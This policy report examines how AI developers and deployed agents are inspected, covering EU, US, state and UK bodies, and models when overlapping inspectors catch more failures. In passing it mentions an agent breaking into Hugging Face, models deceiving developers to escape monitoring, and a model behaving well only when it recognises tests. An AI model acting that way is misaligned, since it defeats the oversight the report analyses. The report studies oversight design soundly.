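# Inspecting AI developers and deployed AI agents: how to divide the work, share information and keep reports reliable

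## Who inspects AI developers and deployed agents today?

Outside inspectors of artificial intelligence (AI) examine the companies that build advanced AI systems, and the systems themselves once they are in use. They try to establish how dangerous a system is, and whether the organisation responsible for it obeys the law and keeps its own safety promises. The field is young. The United Kingdom set up its national testing institute in 2023, the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and in 2025 California passed the first American state law aimed at the most powerful models. Companies still do much of the testing themselves, so outside inspectors mostly check that work or add to it.

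An inspectorate, in the broad sense, is any public or private body that has access to examine an AI developer or a deployed agent and reports what it finds. This includes both a government office that can issue fines and a small non-profit that a company invites in. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A deployed agent is an AI system in use that takes actions, such as running code or making purchases, with little human direction. Its deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, whether or not that organisation built it.

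### What an inspection consists of

Most inspections begin with documents. An inspectorate asks a company how it trained a model, which dangers it looked for and who approved the release. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, opened its enforcement work this way in August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent one set of requests about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. An inspector learns from documents what the company wrote down, which can differ from what its engineers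 do.

Evaluators test a model directly by giving it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and recording how far it gets. The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give evaluators versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testing these versions shows what the model can do when safeguards don't limit it, but evaluators need to test the product that customers receive to learn how well the safeguards work.

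Inspectors who can visit a company and interview its staff can check whether its practice matches its paperwork. For example, they can find out whether the monitoring team described in a policy exists, or whether a manager overruled the team's warnings. This access is new in AI and has come largely through embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff.

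Incident reports require the company to come forward. Slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority. They distinguish it from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Outsiders can also supply leads. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the EU has opened a tool for complaints, another for whistleblowers, and a channel through which companies that build on someone else's model can report its provider.

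Inspecting a developer and inspecting an agent in use differ mainly in who holds the evidence. A developer has the model, the training records and the staff who made the decisions, and an inspector can examine all of them before release. An agent's behaviour also depends on the tools it can reach, the permissions its deployer granted and the outside systems it meets. The deployer holds much of this evidence, or a third party does, such as the AI development platform Hugging Face. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes how an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in summer 2026.

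The methods for inspecting agents are also less mature. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the AI researcher Sayash Kapoor said that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. Older methods check whether the agent booked the right flight, but an inspector who looks only at that result can miss a serious mistake in the steps that led to it.

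### The main inspectorates and their powers

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Inspectorate | Whom it inspects | Powers | Is access compulsory? | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Providers of general-purpose models; AI systems from the same provider as the underlying model; AI inside very large platforms and search engines | Request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections, fine | Yes, for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission, to which the office belongs |
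| EU national market surveillance authorities | Companies responsible for other AI systems | Obtain documents, data sets and source code; monitor remotely; demand corrections; penalise | Yes, but the high-risk duties start only in December 2027 and August 2028 | The authority, which must inform the Commission and other member states of its measures and risk evaluations |
| CAISI (US) | Developers that sign agreements | Test models before and after release | No | Federal agencies; few public reports since June 2026 |
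| National Security Agency and partner agencies (US) | Developers of models above a classified threshold that opt in | Up to 30 days' access before wider release | No | Federal agencies |
| Federal Trade Commission (US) | Most businesses, where a product may deceive or harm consumers | Demand documents and testimony, sue | Yes | The commission; the public, when it sues or publishes a study |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Frontier developers | Receive incident reports within 15 days | Reporting is; the office has no general right to test models | The office; the state attorney general enforces |
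| New York office within the Department of Financial Services | Frontier developers | Receive incident reports within 72 hours | Reporting will be, from 1 January 2027 | The office |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | Frontier developers | Receive incident reports within 72 hours, and yearly audit reports | Reporting and audits will be, in stages from 2027 | Both bodies; the public sees a redacted audit report |
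| UK AI Security Institute | Developers that agree to take part | Test models, publish research | No | The UK government and the developer; the public in part |
| UK sector regulators | Firms in their field | Investigate and penalise under existing law | Yes, within each regulator's remit | The regulator |
| Private evaluators, such as METR | Developers that invite or hire them | Whatever the agreement allows | No | The developer; the public, if the agreement allows |

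The EU assigns AI models and the systems built on them to different supervisors. If a travel company uses a booking agent that a small software firm built on an OpenAI model, the AI Office supervises OpenAI as the model's provider. A national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the AI Act for systems on the market, supervises the agent. If OpenAI had also built the agent, the AI Office would supervise both. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers AI that the EU's own institutions use.

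The duties on model providers began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Every provider must keep technical documentation, share certain information with authorities and with companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Office normally starts with a request for information. Providers can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and the office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient.

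National authorities have wide legal powers under the EU's AI Act. They can obtain source code, and anyone who suspects a breach may complain to them, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. But the duties for "high-risk" systems, which would give them the most to inspect, do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties days before they were due and entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reported. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics, now have until 2 December 2027, and those inside regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Nobody can yet judge from experience, therefore, how well the EU inspects high-risk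 AI. The institutions were also behind schedule. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, counted eight national contact points out of 27 in March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

No US federal law requires a frontier developer to admit inspectors before it releases a model. CAISI's work relies on voluntary agreements and covers unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That longer title has been the unit's official name since autumn 2026. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and in November it had no permanent head. In June administration officials told it to stop issuing public reports on models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security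 Concerns Grow*. Still, its website carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and the unit has since asked for comments on draft guidance for evaluators.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a parallel route by asking developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before wider release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The National Security Agency, in consultation with other agencies, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. The order bars any reading that would require licensing or preclearance, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*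 reported.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, can order a company to answer questions and produce records. In September 2025 it sent these orders to seven companies that offer companion chatbots. But its remit is unfair or deceptive business conduct, and a model can be dangerous even if its developer hasn't deceived anyone.

State laws cover some of what federal law does not. California's act has applied since January 2026, and New York's amended act and the Illinois act both take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Illinois defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident,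 to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. Law firms' summaries differ on New York's definition. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, puts the threshold at 100 people, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* treats the three states' definitions as virtually identical.

Each state also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. In California's act, these include harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass, and loss of control over a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The 15-day and 72-hour limits shrink to 24 hours in Illinois when people face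 an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then notify the police or another public safety authority.

Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, starting on 1 January 2028. The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and explain each deviation. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state. Developers must also publish a risk plan starting on 1 January 2028. It is unclear from the summaries whether incident reporting begins then or a year earlier.

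In Britain, developers choose whether to submit models for testing before release, and older laws apply afterwards. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, but no policing power, as a Bloomberg columnist noted in Mint. Anthropic reportedly did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute before releasing it to approved partners on 1 September 2026, although it gave similar American organisations access. This was the first Anthropic model the institute had not tested before release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The company gave no public reason. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier, so voluntary testing still worked when a developer agreed to it.

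After release, British regulators oversee AI within their own fields: the Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data, Ofcom covers online safety, and the Financial Conduct Authority covers finance. They can compel answers, but none has general responsibility for frontier models. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal framework "patchy and confused" in September 2026 and asked for an independent oversight body and a statutory footing for the institute.

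Private evaluators everywhere need developers' consent. METR, a Californian research group that tests frontier models, is the best known. The Associated Press pointed out that developers can limit such groups' access or do without their evaluations.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a short document that gives private inspection a larger role. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general.

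The accord commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
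4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks have long used a similar arrangement, but in banking a public supervisor with legal powers oversees the layers. The accord provides no such supervisor. It is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, although its text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it morally binding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

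Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed that the accord also sets up no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The companies promise only to meet regularly and agree on standards. Until they agree, two auditors could approve two companies after quite different examinations, and an outsider could not tell which company was safer. The reports go to each company's own board, whereas an Illinois audit will also go to the state and, in redacted form, to the public. By November the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies keep their promises.

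### Overlap, duplication, redundancy and silos

In *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, distinguishes three conditions that critics tend to lump together as "too many regulators". Fragmentation means that more than one agency works in the same broad area and that service could improve. Overlap means that agencies have similar goals, do similar things or serve similar people. Duplication means that they do the same things for the same people. GAO places the three on a continuum because fragmentation and overlap can be early signs of duplication. It adds that a complex or very large problem may justify several agencies.

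GAO wrote its definitions for public services, and inspection needs slightly different ones. Overlap exists when two or more inspectorates have authority over the same company, system or risk. For example, from 2027 a large developer that loses control of a model may have to report the event to both California and New York.

Duplication is narrower than overlap. It occurs when two inspectorates do the same work and the second learns nothing new. Some American officials complained of duplication in June 2026, when they thought the executive order had directed a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. Whether they were right depends on whether the classified tests measure something that CAISI's tests cannot. If they do, the work overlaps but is not duplicated.

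Redundancy is overlap that raises the chance of catching a failure, because the inspectorates miss different things. If one inspectorate checks the final booking made by Kapoor's flight-booking agent and another reads the full record of the agent's steps, the second can find an error that the first would miss. If both checked only the booking, the second would add cost but catch few extra errors.

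An information silo forms when one inspectorate has information that another needs but does not receive. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that a US official justified the request by saying that the developers are American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. During such a review, American testers can learn things about a model that their British colleagues cannot check.

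Inspectorates seldom observe danger directly, so they infer it from signals: reports, test results and complaints. They can miss something dangerous or raise a false alarm about something safe. People also consider what they stand to gain or lose when they decide what to report. A reporting incentive is any penalty, reward or target that changes that decision, such as Illinois's fine of up to $1 million for a first failure to report an incident.

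Whoever organises this work faces three problems. When several inspectorates cover the same developer or agent, someone must decide where a second examination would catch failures that the first missed and where it would only repeat the effort. Inspectorates also withhold information from one another, sometimes because the law or a contract requires it and sometimes out of rivalry or national interest, so one can approve a system without seeing a warning that another holds. Finally, all inspectorates rely on reports from people with something to gain or lose, so a badly chosen penalty, reward or target can leave an inspectorate with too few reports, too many, or misleading ones.

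## When does a second inspectorate catch more failures?

Government reformers have usually treated overlapping agencies as waste, and most academic writing on the subject agrees, as Doran observed in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011). The political scientist Martin Landau made the best-known case against this view in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He recalls a flight on which something went wrong with the rudder. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, and Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it has more parts than it needs.

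Landau thought the same of public bodies. In a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he argued that an organisation cut down to the minimum number of parts could not detect its errors, because nobody else's work would reveal them. He also warned managers against fixing on one procedure before they understood the problem, since the savings would be false and the control would be a ritual. That warning applies to the inspection of AI agents, where methods are still immature. By his reasoning, the lack of a single testing method in the White House accord has an advantage, because it keeps several methods in use and one of them may catch what the others miss.

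In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann proposed feeding the same data into several unreliable machines and accepting the majority's answer, as Downer recounts in *When Failure is an Option* (2009). The whole could then be more reliable than any of its parts. If two parts each have a 0.0001 probability of failing over some period, and they fail independently, the probability that both fail is only 0.00000001. Similarly, if inspectors each missed 30% of dangerous models, independently of one another, two inspectors would both miss only 9% of them, and three would all miss 2.7%.

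These figures are correct only if the inspectors' mistakes are unrelated, someone acts when just one of them reports a problem, and each works as hard as it would alone. None of these conditions is certain to hold for AI inspectorates.

### When inspectors miss the same things

Let q be the probability that an inspector misses a dangerous model, and let r be the correlation between two inspectors' misses. At r = 0 one inspector's miss tells us nothing about the other's, and at r = 1 they always miss the same models. The probability that both miss is then

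q² + r·q(1−q).

With q = 0.3, both inspectors miss 9% of dangerous models at r = 0 and 19.5% at r = 0.5. At r = 1 they miss 30%, the same as one inspector alone. At r = 0.5, the second inspector would miss 65% of the dangerous models that the first missed, compared with 30% if the inspectors were independent.

A weaker inspector can therefore be the better addition. Suppose a government could add either a second inspector as good as the first, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, or one that misses half of all dangerous models, but independently of the first. The joint miss rate would be 15% with the weaker inspector and 19.5% with the stronger one. Two inspectors who specialise can do better still, because the correlation can be negative if each is good at what the other is bad at.

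A shared cause can easily defeat backups. A Boeing 747 can fly relatively safely on one of its four engines, so the aviation industry considered the loss of all four practically impossible. In June 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean, and the crew could restart them only after the aircraft had lost height and left the cloud. Downer also describes a United Airlines DC-10 whose tail engine exploded in July 1989. Fragments of the engine cut all three hydraulic systems for the aircraft's controls. In 1996, the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. An identical backup took over, ran into the same number and shut down milliseconds later.

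Adding more backups of the same kind doesn't help much in such cases. According to *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, no amount of redundancy can bring the chance of total failure below the chance of a failure with a common cause. Suppose each inspector misses 30% of dangerous models. All of them miss the same 10%, which have a flaw that no inspector's tests can reveal, but their other misses are independent. Two inspectors together then miss 14% of dangerous models, three miss 11%, four miss just over 10%, and a hundred would still miss 10%.

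AI inspectors share several sources of error. If they score a model on the same benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks, any gaps in the benchmark affect all of their scores. They also depend on the same documents from the developer, so if the developer has misunderstood what its model did, it will pass the misunderstanding on to all of them. Few experts know how to test a frontier model, and many of those who do have read the same papers and look for the same dangers.

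The law can also create a shared blind spot. The three state acts use the same computing threshold, so none of them would cover a dangerous model trained with less computing. A model could also mislead every inspector who relied on testing if it recognised tests and behaved well during them. An inspector who interviewed staff or read records of real use would be more likely to notice.

Inspectorates also have a reason to use the same methods. An inspectorate that misses a danger using the usual method can point out that the others missed it too, but if it had chosen an unusual method, it would have to defend that choice alone.

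Governments seldom select overlapping bodies for their independence from each other. Doran traces overlapping programmes in the United States to the committees of Congress, which have overlapping remits and gain by creating their own programmes. Two inspectorates that overlap by accident in this way can still miss different failures, but someone has to check that they do.

### Who may halt a release

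A second inspectorate catches more failures only if somebody acts on its findings. When two inspectors disagree, the rule for deciding between them matters as much as the quality of their work.

Suppose each inspector misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. The table compares four rules.

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models halted |
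|---|---|---|
| One inspector decides | 30% | 10% |
| Two inspectors, either may halt | 9% | 19% |
| Two inspectors, both must agree to halt | 51% | 1% |
| Three inspectors, two must agree to halt | 21.6% | 2.8% |

If either inspector may halt a release, misses fall sharply but false alarms nearly double. If both must agree, false alarms almost disappear, but more than half of the dangerous models get through, so adding a second inspectorate under this rule would make the public less safe than having only one. Von Neumann's majority rule produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single inspector, but it requires a third inspectorate. These effects are weaker if the inspectors' errors of each kind have a correlation of 0.5. The pair then misses 19.5% of dangerous models and wrongly halts 14.5% of safe ones when either may halt a release, and misses 40.5% and wrongly halts 5.5% when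 both must agree.

The choice between the two-inspector rules depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Adding a second inspector, and letting either one halt a release, catches about 10 more dangerous models but also halts about 85 more safe ones, or roughly eight for each extra catch. The rule is worth adopting if releasing a dangerous model does more than eight times the harm of delaying a safe one. That is easy to believe of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but much less obvious for an AI agent that sometimes books the wrong hotel.

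In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993), the political scientist Larry Heimann extended Landau's theory, arguing that a theory of reliable organisations has to cover both what statisticians call type I and type II errors. For a space agency, these are launching an unsafe shuttle and holding back a safe one. He used the theory to examine how NASA was run before and after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. His later book, *Acceptable Risks* (1997), covered both NASA and the Food and Drug Administration, which decides on new medicines. Li (2015), in *An Economic Analysis of Regulatory Overlap and Regulatory Competition*, summarises the book as finding that redundant systems can prevent type I errors but make type II errors more likely. That matches the second row of the table, where each unit can stop a launch. If a launch needed only one unit's approval, extra units would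 have the opposite effect.

Li studied several Chinese agencies that had authority over foreign investment. Each agency required its own approval, so investors had to satisfy them all and faced long delays and high costs. The theory of competing regulators had predicted that one agency would step in where another failed. Li suggests that competition between agencies may work differently when they enforce the law than when they grant permits. An extra permit office adds an obstacle for every applicant, while an extra enforcement office mostly affects companies that someone already suspects.

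Few of today's AI inspectors can halt anything. Where testing is voluntary, they can only report what they find, and the developer decides whether to release. A developer eager to launch might discount a warning from one evaluator if another has raised none. The result is close to an unintended "both must agree" rule, under which the developer acts only if both evaluators raise a warning.

All the redundancy still depends on one decision-maker. In 1989 a British Midland 737 crashed at Kegworth, in England, after one of its two engines failed and the pilot shut down the working one. Downer uses the crash to show that redundant parts need something to decide which of them has failed, and that this decider usually has no backup. It cannot easily have one, because two deciders would need a third to settle their disagreements. Under the White House accord the decider is a committee of the company's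 own board, and adding auditors does not help if that committee ignores them.

### When inspectors rely on one another

People, unlike engines, may slacken when others are doing the same job. The political scientist Scott Sagan raised this objection after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American officials rushed to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that the extra guards could make the sites less secure. A single traitor or mistake might disable the whole force, guards might shirk because they expected colleagues to do the work, and people who felt better protected might take greater risks.

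A small model with invented numbers shows how shirking can cancel the benefit of a second inspector. An inspector chooses the probability e of detecting a danger. This takes effort e²/2, so each further improvement takes more effort than the last. The inspector values detection at v, between 0 and 1, no matter who makes the discovery. Working alone, it gains v·e − e²/2, which is highest when e = v. At v = 0.7, it catches 70% of dangers.

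Now add an identical colleague. The first inspector's effort makes a difference only when the colleague misses, so the value of trying falls from v to v(1−e). Each settles on e = v/(1+v), and the chance that at least one of them detects the danger is

1 − 1/(1+v)².

At v = 0.7, each inspector now catches 41% of dangers and the pair catches 65%, compared with 70% for one inspector alone. At v = 0.3, the pair catches 41%, compared with 30% for one alone. The pair catches more than a single inspector only when v is below about 0.618. A second inspector therefore helps most beside one who would make little effort alone, because a diligent inspector has more effort to withdraw.

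The pair at v = 0.7 also spends about 30% less on effort in total. Someone who values detection no more than the inspectors do might accept slightly worse detection for that saving. But the public bears the harm from a missed danger and probably values detection more.

Changing who gets the credit can reverse the result. Suppose an inspector gains v only if it finds the danger itself, and the two split the credit if both find it. Each then chooses e = v/(1+v/2). At v = 0.7, each catches 52% of dangers and together they catch about 77%, which is more than one inspector would catch alone. Two inspectors remain better than one until v reaches about 0.83. But rewarding the finder also gives each inspector a reason to keep leads to itself and to call doubtful results discoveries.

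Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, proved a more general version of the result. A team of n members guards a system that contains an error with probability p. Each member misses the error with probability q and pays a private cost c(q), which rises as the member becomes more careful. If all of them miss, the system crashes and each suffers a penalty B. A member stops taking more care when the cost of doing so equals the reduction in its expected penalty:

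p·qⁿ⁻¹·B = −c′(q).

As n grows, each member relies more on the others and lets q rise. Multiplying both sides by q and dividing by B gives the chance of a crash, p·qⁿ = −q·c′(q)/B. So a crash becomes less likely only if −q·c′(q) falls as members become more careless. This requires the saving from a little more carelessness to shrink quickly, so that members soon stop finding it worthwhile. If each halving of the miss rate costs an inspector the same amount, −q·c′(q) stays constant and the size of the team makes no difference, because the members' added carelessness exactly cancels the benefit of their numbers.

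In reply to Sagan, Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, questioned how strong these effects are in practice. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), he showed that Sagan's result depends heavily on how shirking is modelled. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead lowered it by 15% of its current level, and then by 5%. The table shows the results calculated from these assumptions, treating the guards' failures as independent.

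| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each extra guard cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In all three versions, a second guard is worth adding. They differ on whether a fourth and fifth are, and we cannot tell from theory alone which version is right. Bunn thought the first version was the least plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not expect each guard's effort to collapse once a handful have been hired.

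He also saw ways that adding people could improve each person's work. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if the force were larger. With a larger force, a plant can also require that nobody performs a critical task alone. Similarly, an evaluator who doubts an AI developer's safety claims may find it easier to speak up if another evaluator has seen the same model.

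But Bunn added a danger that Sagan had left out, which is that hurried recruitment can lower standards, shorten training and tire existing staff. He cited interviews suggesting that all three had happened at some plants after 2001. AI inspectorates recruit from a small group of specialists. If a new inspectorate hired its staff from an existing one, it could weaken the existing one while adding people who think the same way.

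A later simulation suggests that correlated failures, which share a common cause, matter more than shirking. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system as guards were added. Correlated failures could make the larger force less secure than the smaller one. Shirking mostly wasted effort and made those failures more damaging. The simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses rather than on observations of guards, so it compares the mechanisms within one model and doesn't measure how common each is.

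Inspectors may also differ in what they want. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political principal, such as a legislature, that decides how many agencies should handle the same task. The agencies have their own views about policy and choose how hard to work. In the model, having several agencies can help the principal when their views differ from its own, but it helps less if even one agency wants roughly what the principal wants. Several agencies can also achieve less than one would, because each may leave the work to another. The principal may not need a second agency if it can credibly threaten to take the task away from the first.

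A legislature that wants strict testing therefore gains little by adding a rival to an inspectorate that is already strict. It gains more if the existing inspectorate has little enthusiasm for strict testing and is hard to replace. Private evaluators can be replaced too, but the developer usually decides whether to invite them back. The threat of replacement therefore pushes them to serve the developer's interest, and the public can't rely on it as a substitute for a second inspector.

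Researchers can measure much of this. American nuclear plants stage mock attacks with harmless weapons, and Bunn proposed using the results to learn how the size of a guard force affects its performance. He acknowledged that guards who know they are being tested may try harder than usual. AI inspectorates could run a similar exercise by planting known flaws in test models and giving the models to two teams, first with neither team aware of the other and then with both aware. The first round would show how often each team misses a flaw and how often both miss the same one. If the teams did worse in the second round, that would suggest they were relying on each other.

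### Are separate inspectors harder to capture?

An inspectorate can also ignore a danger deliberately. Economists call a regulator captured when it comes to serve the company it oversees, perhaps in return for money, future jobs or, in AI, continued access to models. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, argued that dividing the work among several regulators makes capture harder, even if all of them are self-interested.

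They argue that a regulator can discover something damaging and offer to keep quiet in return for a favour. To keep the regulator honest, the government has to reward it for reporting at least as much as the company would pay for its silence. Separating regulators can reduce the reward needed, as a simplified example with invented figures shows.

Suppose a developer has two secrets about a model. Keeping both hidden is worth $8 million to the developer, but keeping only one hidden is worth $2 million, because the other will already have alarmed the public. A single inspector who knows both secrets could demand up to $8 million for silence. Now suppose two inspectors each know a different secret, and neither knows what the other will do. The first inspector's silence is worth $6 million to the developer if the second keeps quiet, but only $2 million if the second reports. An inspector who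 wants to be sure the developer will accept can therefore ask for no more than $2 million. Rewards of a little over $2 million each would keep both inspectors honest, whereas a single inspector would need a reward of more than $8 million.

The result depends on these cautious offers. An inspector willing to gamble that its colleague would stay silent could ask for nearly $6 million, and much of the advantage would disappear. Laffont and Martimort explicitly assume that regulators make offers the company accepts whatever its characteristics. The inspectors in the example also must not bargain together. If they shared everything they knew and negotiated as one, they could charge what one inspector would, which is a problem for proposals that inspectorates pool their evidence. Each inspector also needs its own source of support. If a developer pays two evaluators, chooses both and can dismiss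 both, separating them does little to protect either one's judgement.

Dividing the work also has drawbacks. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort 1999) compares two regulators acting in turn with a single one. With two, the company kept less of the profit it makes from knowing its own business better than the regulator does, but the economy used its resources less efficiently, so some of what looked like firmness towards the company was waste. Li lists increased capture among the risks of overlapping agencies in China. When several offices have discretion over a company's plans, the company has more officials it can try to win over.

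Some tasks may also be better kept in one agency. In the formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), an agency with competing missions suffers from unclear priorities but can still do better than separate agencies if its tasks need coordination. The paper therefore questions the thinking behind the reorganisations that followed the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the American housing crash, which were meant to give each agency a sharper focus. *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (Ting, 2002) gives another reason. A legislature that wants more effort than an agency would choose can promise the agency a reward for succeeding at all its tasks, an incentive it cannot use when two agencies have one task each.

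Laffont and Martimort's regulators each look at a different part of the company. Splitting the inspection this way makes silence cheaper to prevent, but unlike repeating the inspection, it provides no backup, because nobody else will find what one regulator overlooks. If a government sends one team to test a model for cyberattack skills and another to test it for biological risks, it gains some protection against capture but none against honest mistakes. To guard against both, it would have to let the teams' work overlap where a missed problem would do the most harm.

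### When a second AI inspectorate is worth having

The formula for joint misses can be turned into a rough test. Adding an equally good inspector who can halt a release on its own reduces the share of dangerous models that slip through by

q(1−q)(1−r).

With q = 0.3, the gain is 21 percentage points for independent inspectors, 10.5 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 2 at 0.9. The gain is also small when the first inspector misses almost nothing, and when both miss almost everything. A second inspection is worthwhile if the gain, multiplied by the share of models that are dangerous and by the harm a dangerous model would do, exceeds the cost of wrongly halting more safe models plus the cost of the inspection itself. Nobody knows these quantities precisely for frontier AI, but the test still rules out some arrangements and favours others.

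If California and New York both merely file the same developer's account of an incident, the correlation between the two offices is close to 1, and the second adds almost no chance of noticing that the account is wrong. The second office would add more if it questioned the deployer or another affected party, such as Hugging Face in the 2026 break-in. Similarly, if a developer hired one firm for both the Illinois audit and the external audit under the White House accord, and gave it the same files for each, the second audit would be unlikely to catch a mistake that the first had missed.

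Combining different methods looks much better. The AI Office can compel a provider to answer questions. An embedded evaluator can ask engineers whether those answers describe what happens. Testers can then try the model on tasks that neither the documents nor the engineers covered. Each method may be weak alone, but their misses will probably have different causes. It is easier to keep the inspections independent if all the inspectors record their conclusions before seeing each other's, since an inspector who knows that a colleague found nothing may stop looking sooner.

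The second inspectorate also needs a reason to work. Its findings should be recorded under its own name, so that an overseer can later see who examined a model and what they missed. If two inspectors sign a report and neither is responsible for a particular part, each can assume that the other did the difficult work. The four layers of the White House accord carry this risk. An external auditor may trust the internal team, the internal team may expect the auditor to catch what it misses, and the engineers may ship sooner because so many people will check their model.

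An overseer has to decide in advance what happens when the inspectors disagree. For dangers such as biological weapons, where a miss could kill many people, a warning from either inspector should be enough to delay a release until someone has resolved it. Someone outside the developer needs the power to enforce that delay, because otherwise the developer can treat the second inspectorate's warning as just another opinion to weigh against its commercial plans. For ordinary faults, it may be better to require agreement or ask a third inspector.

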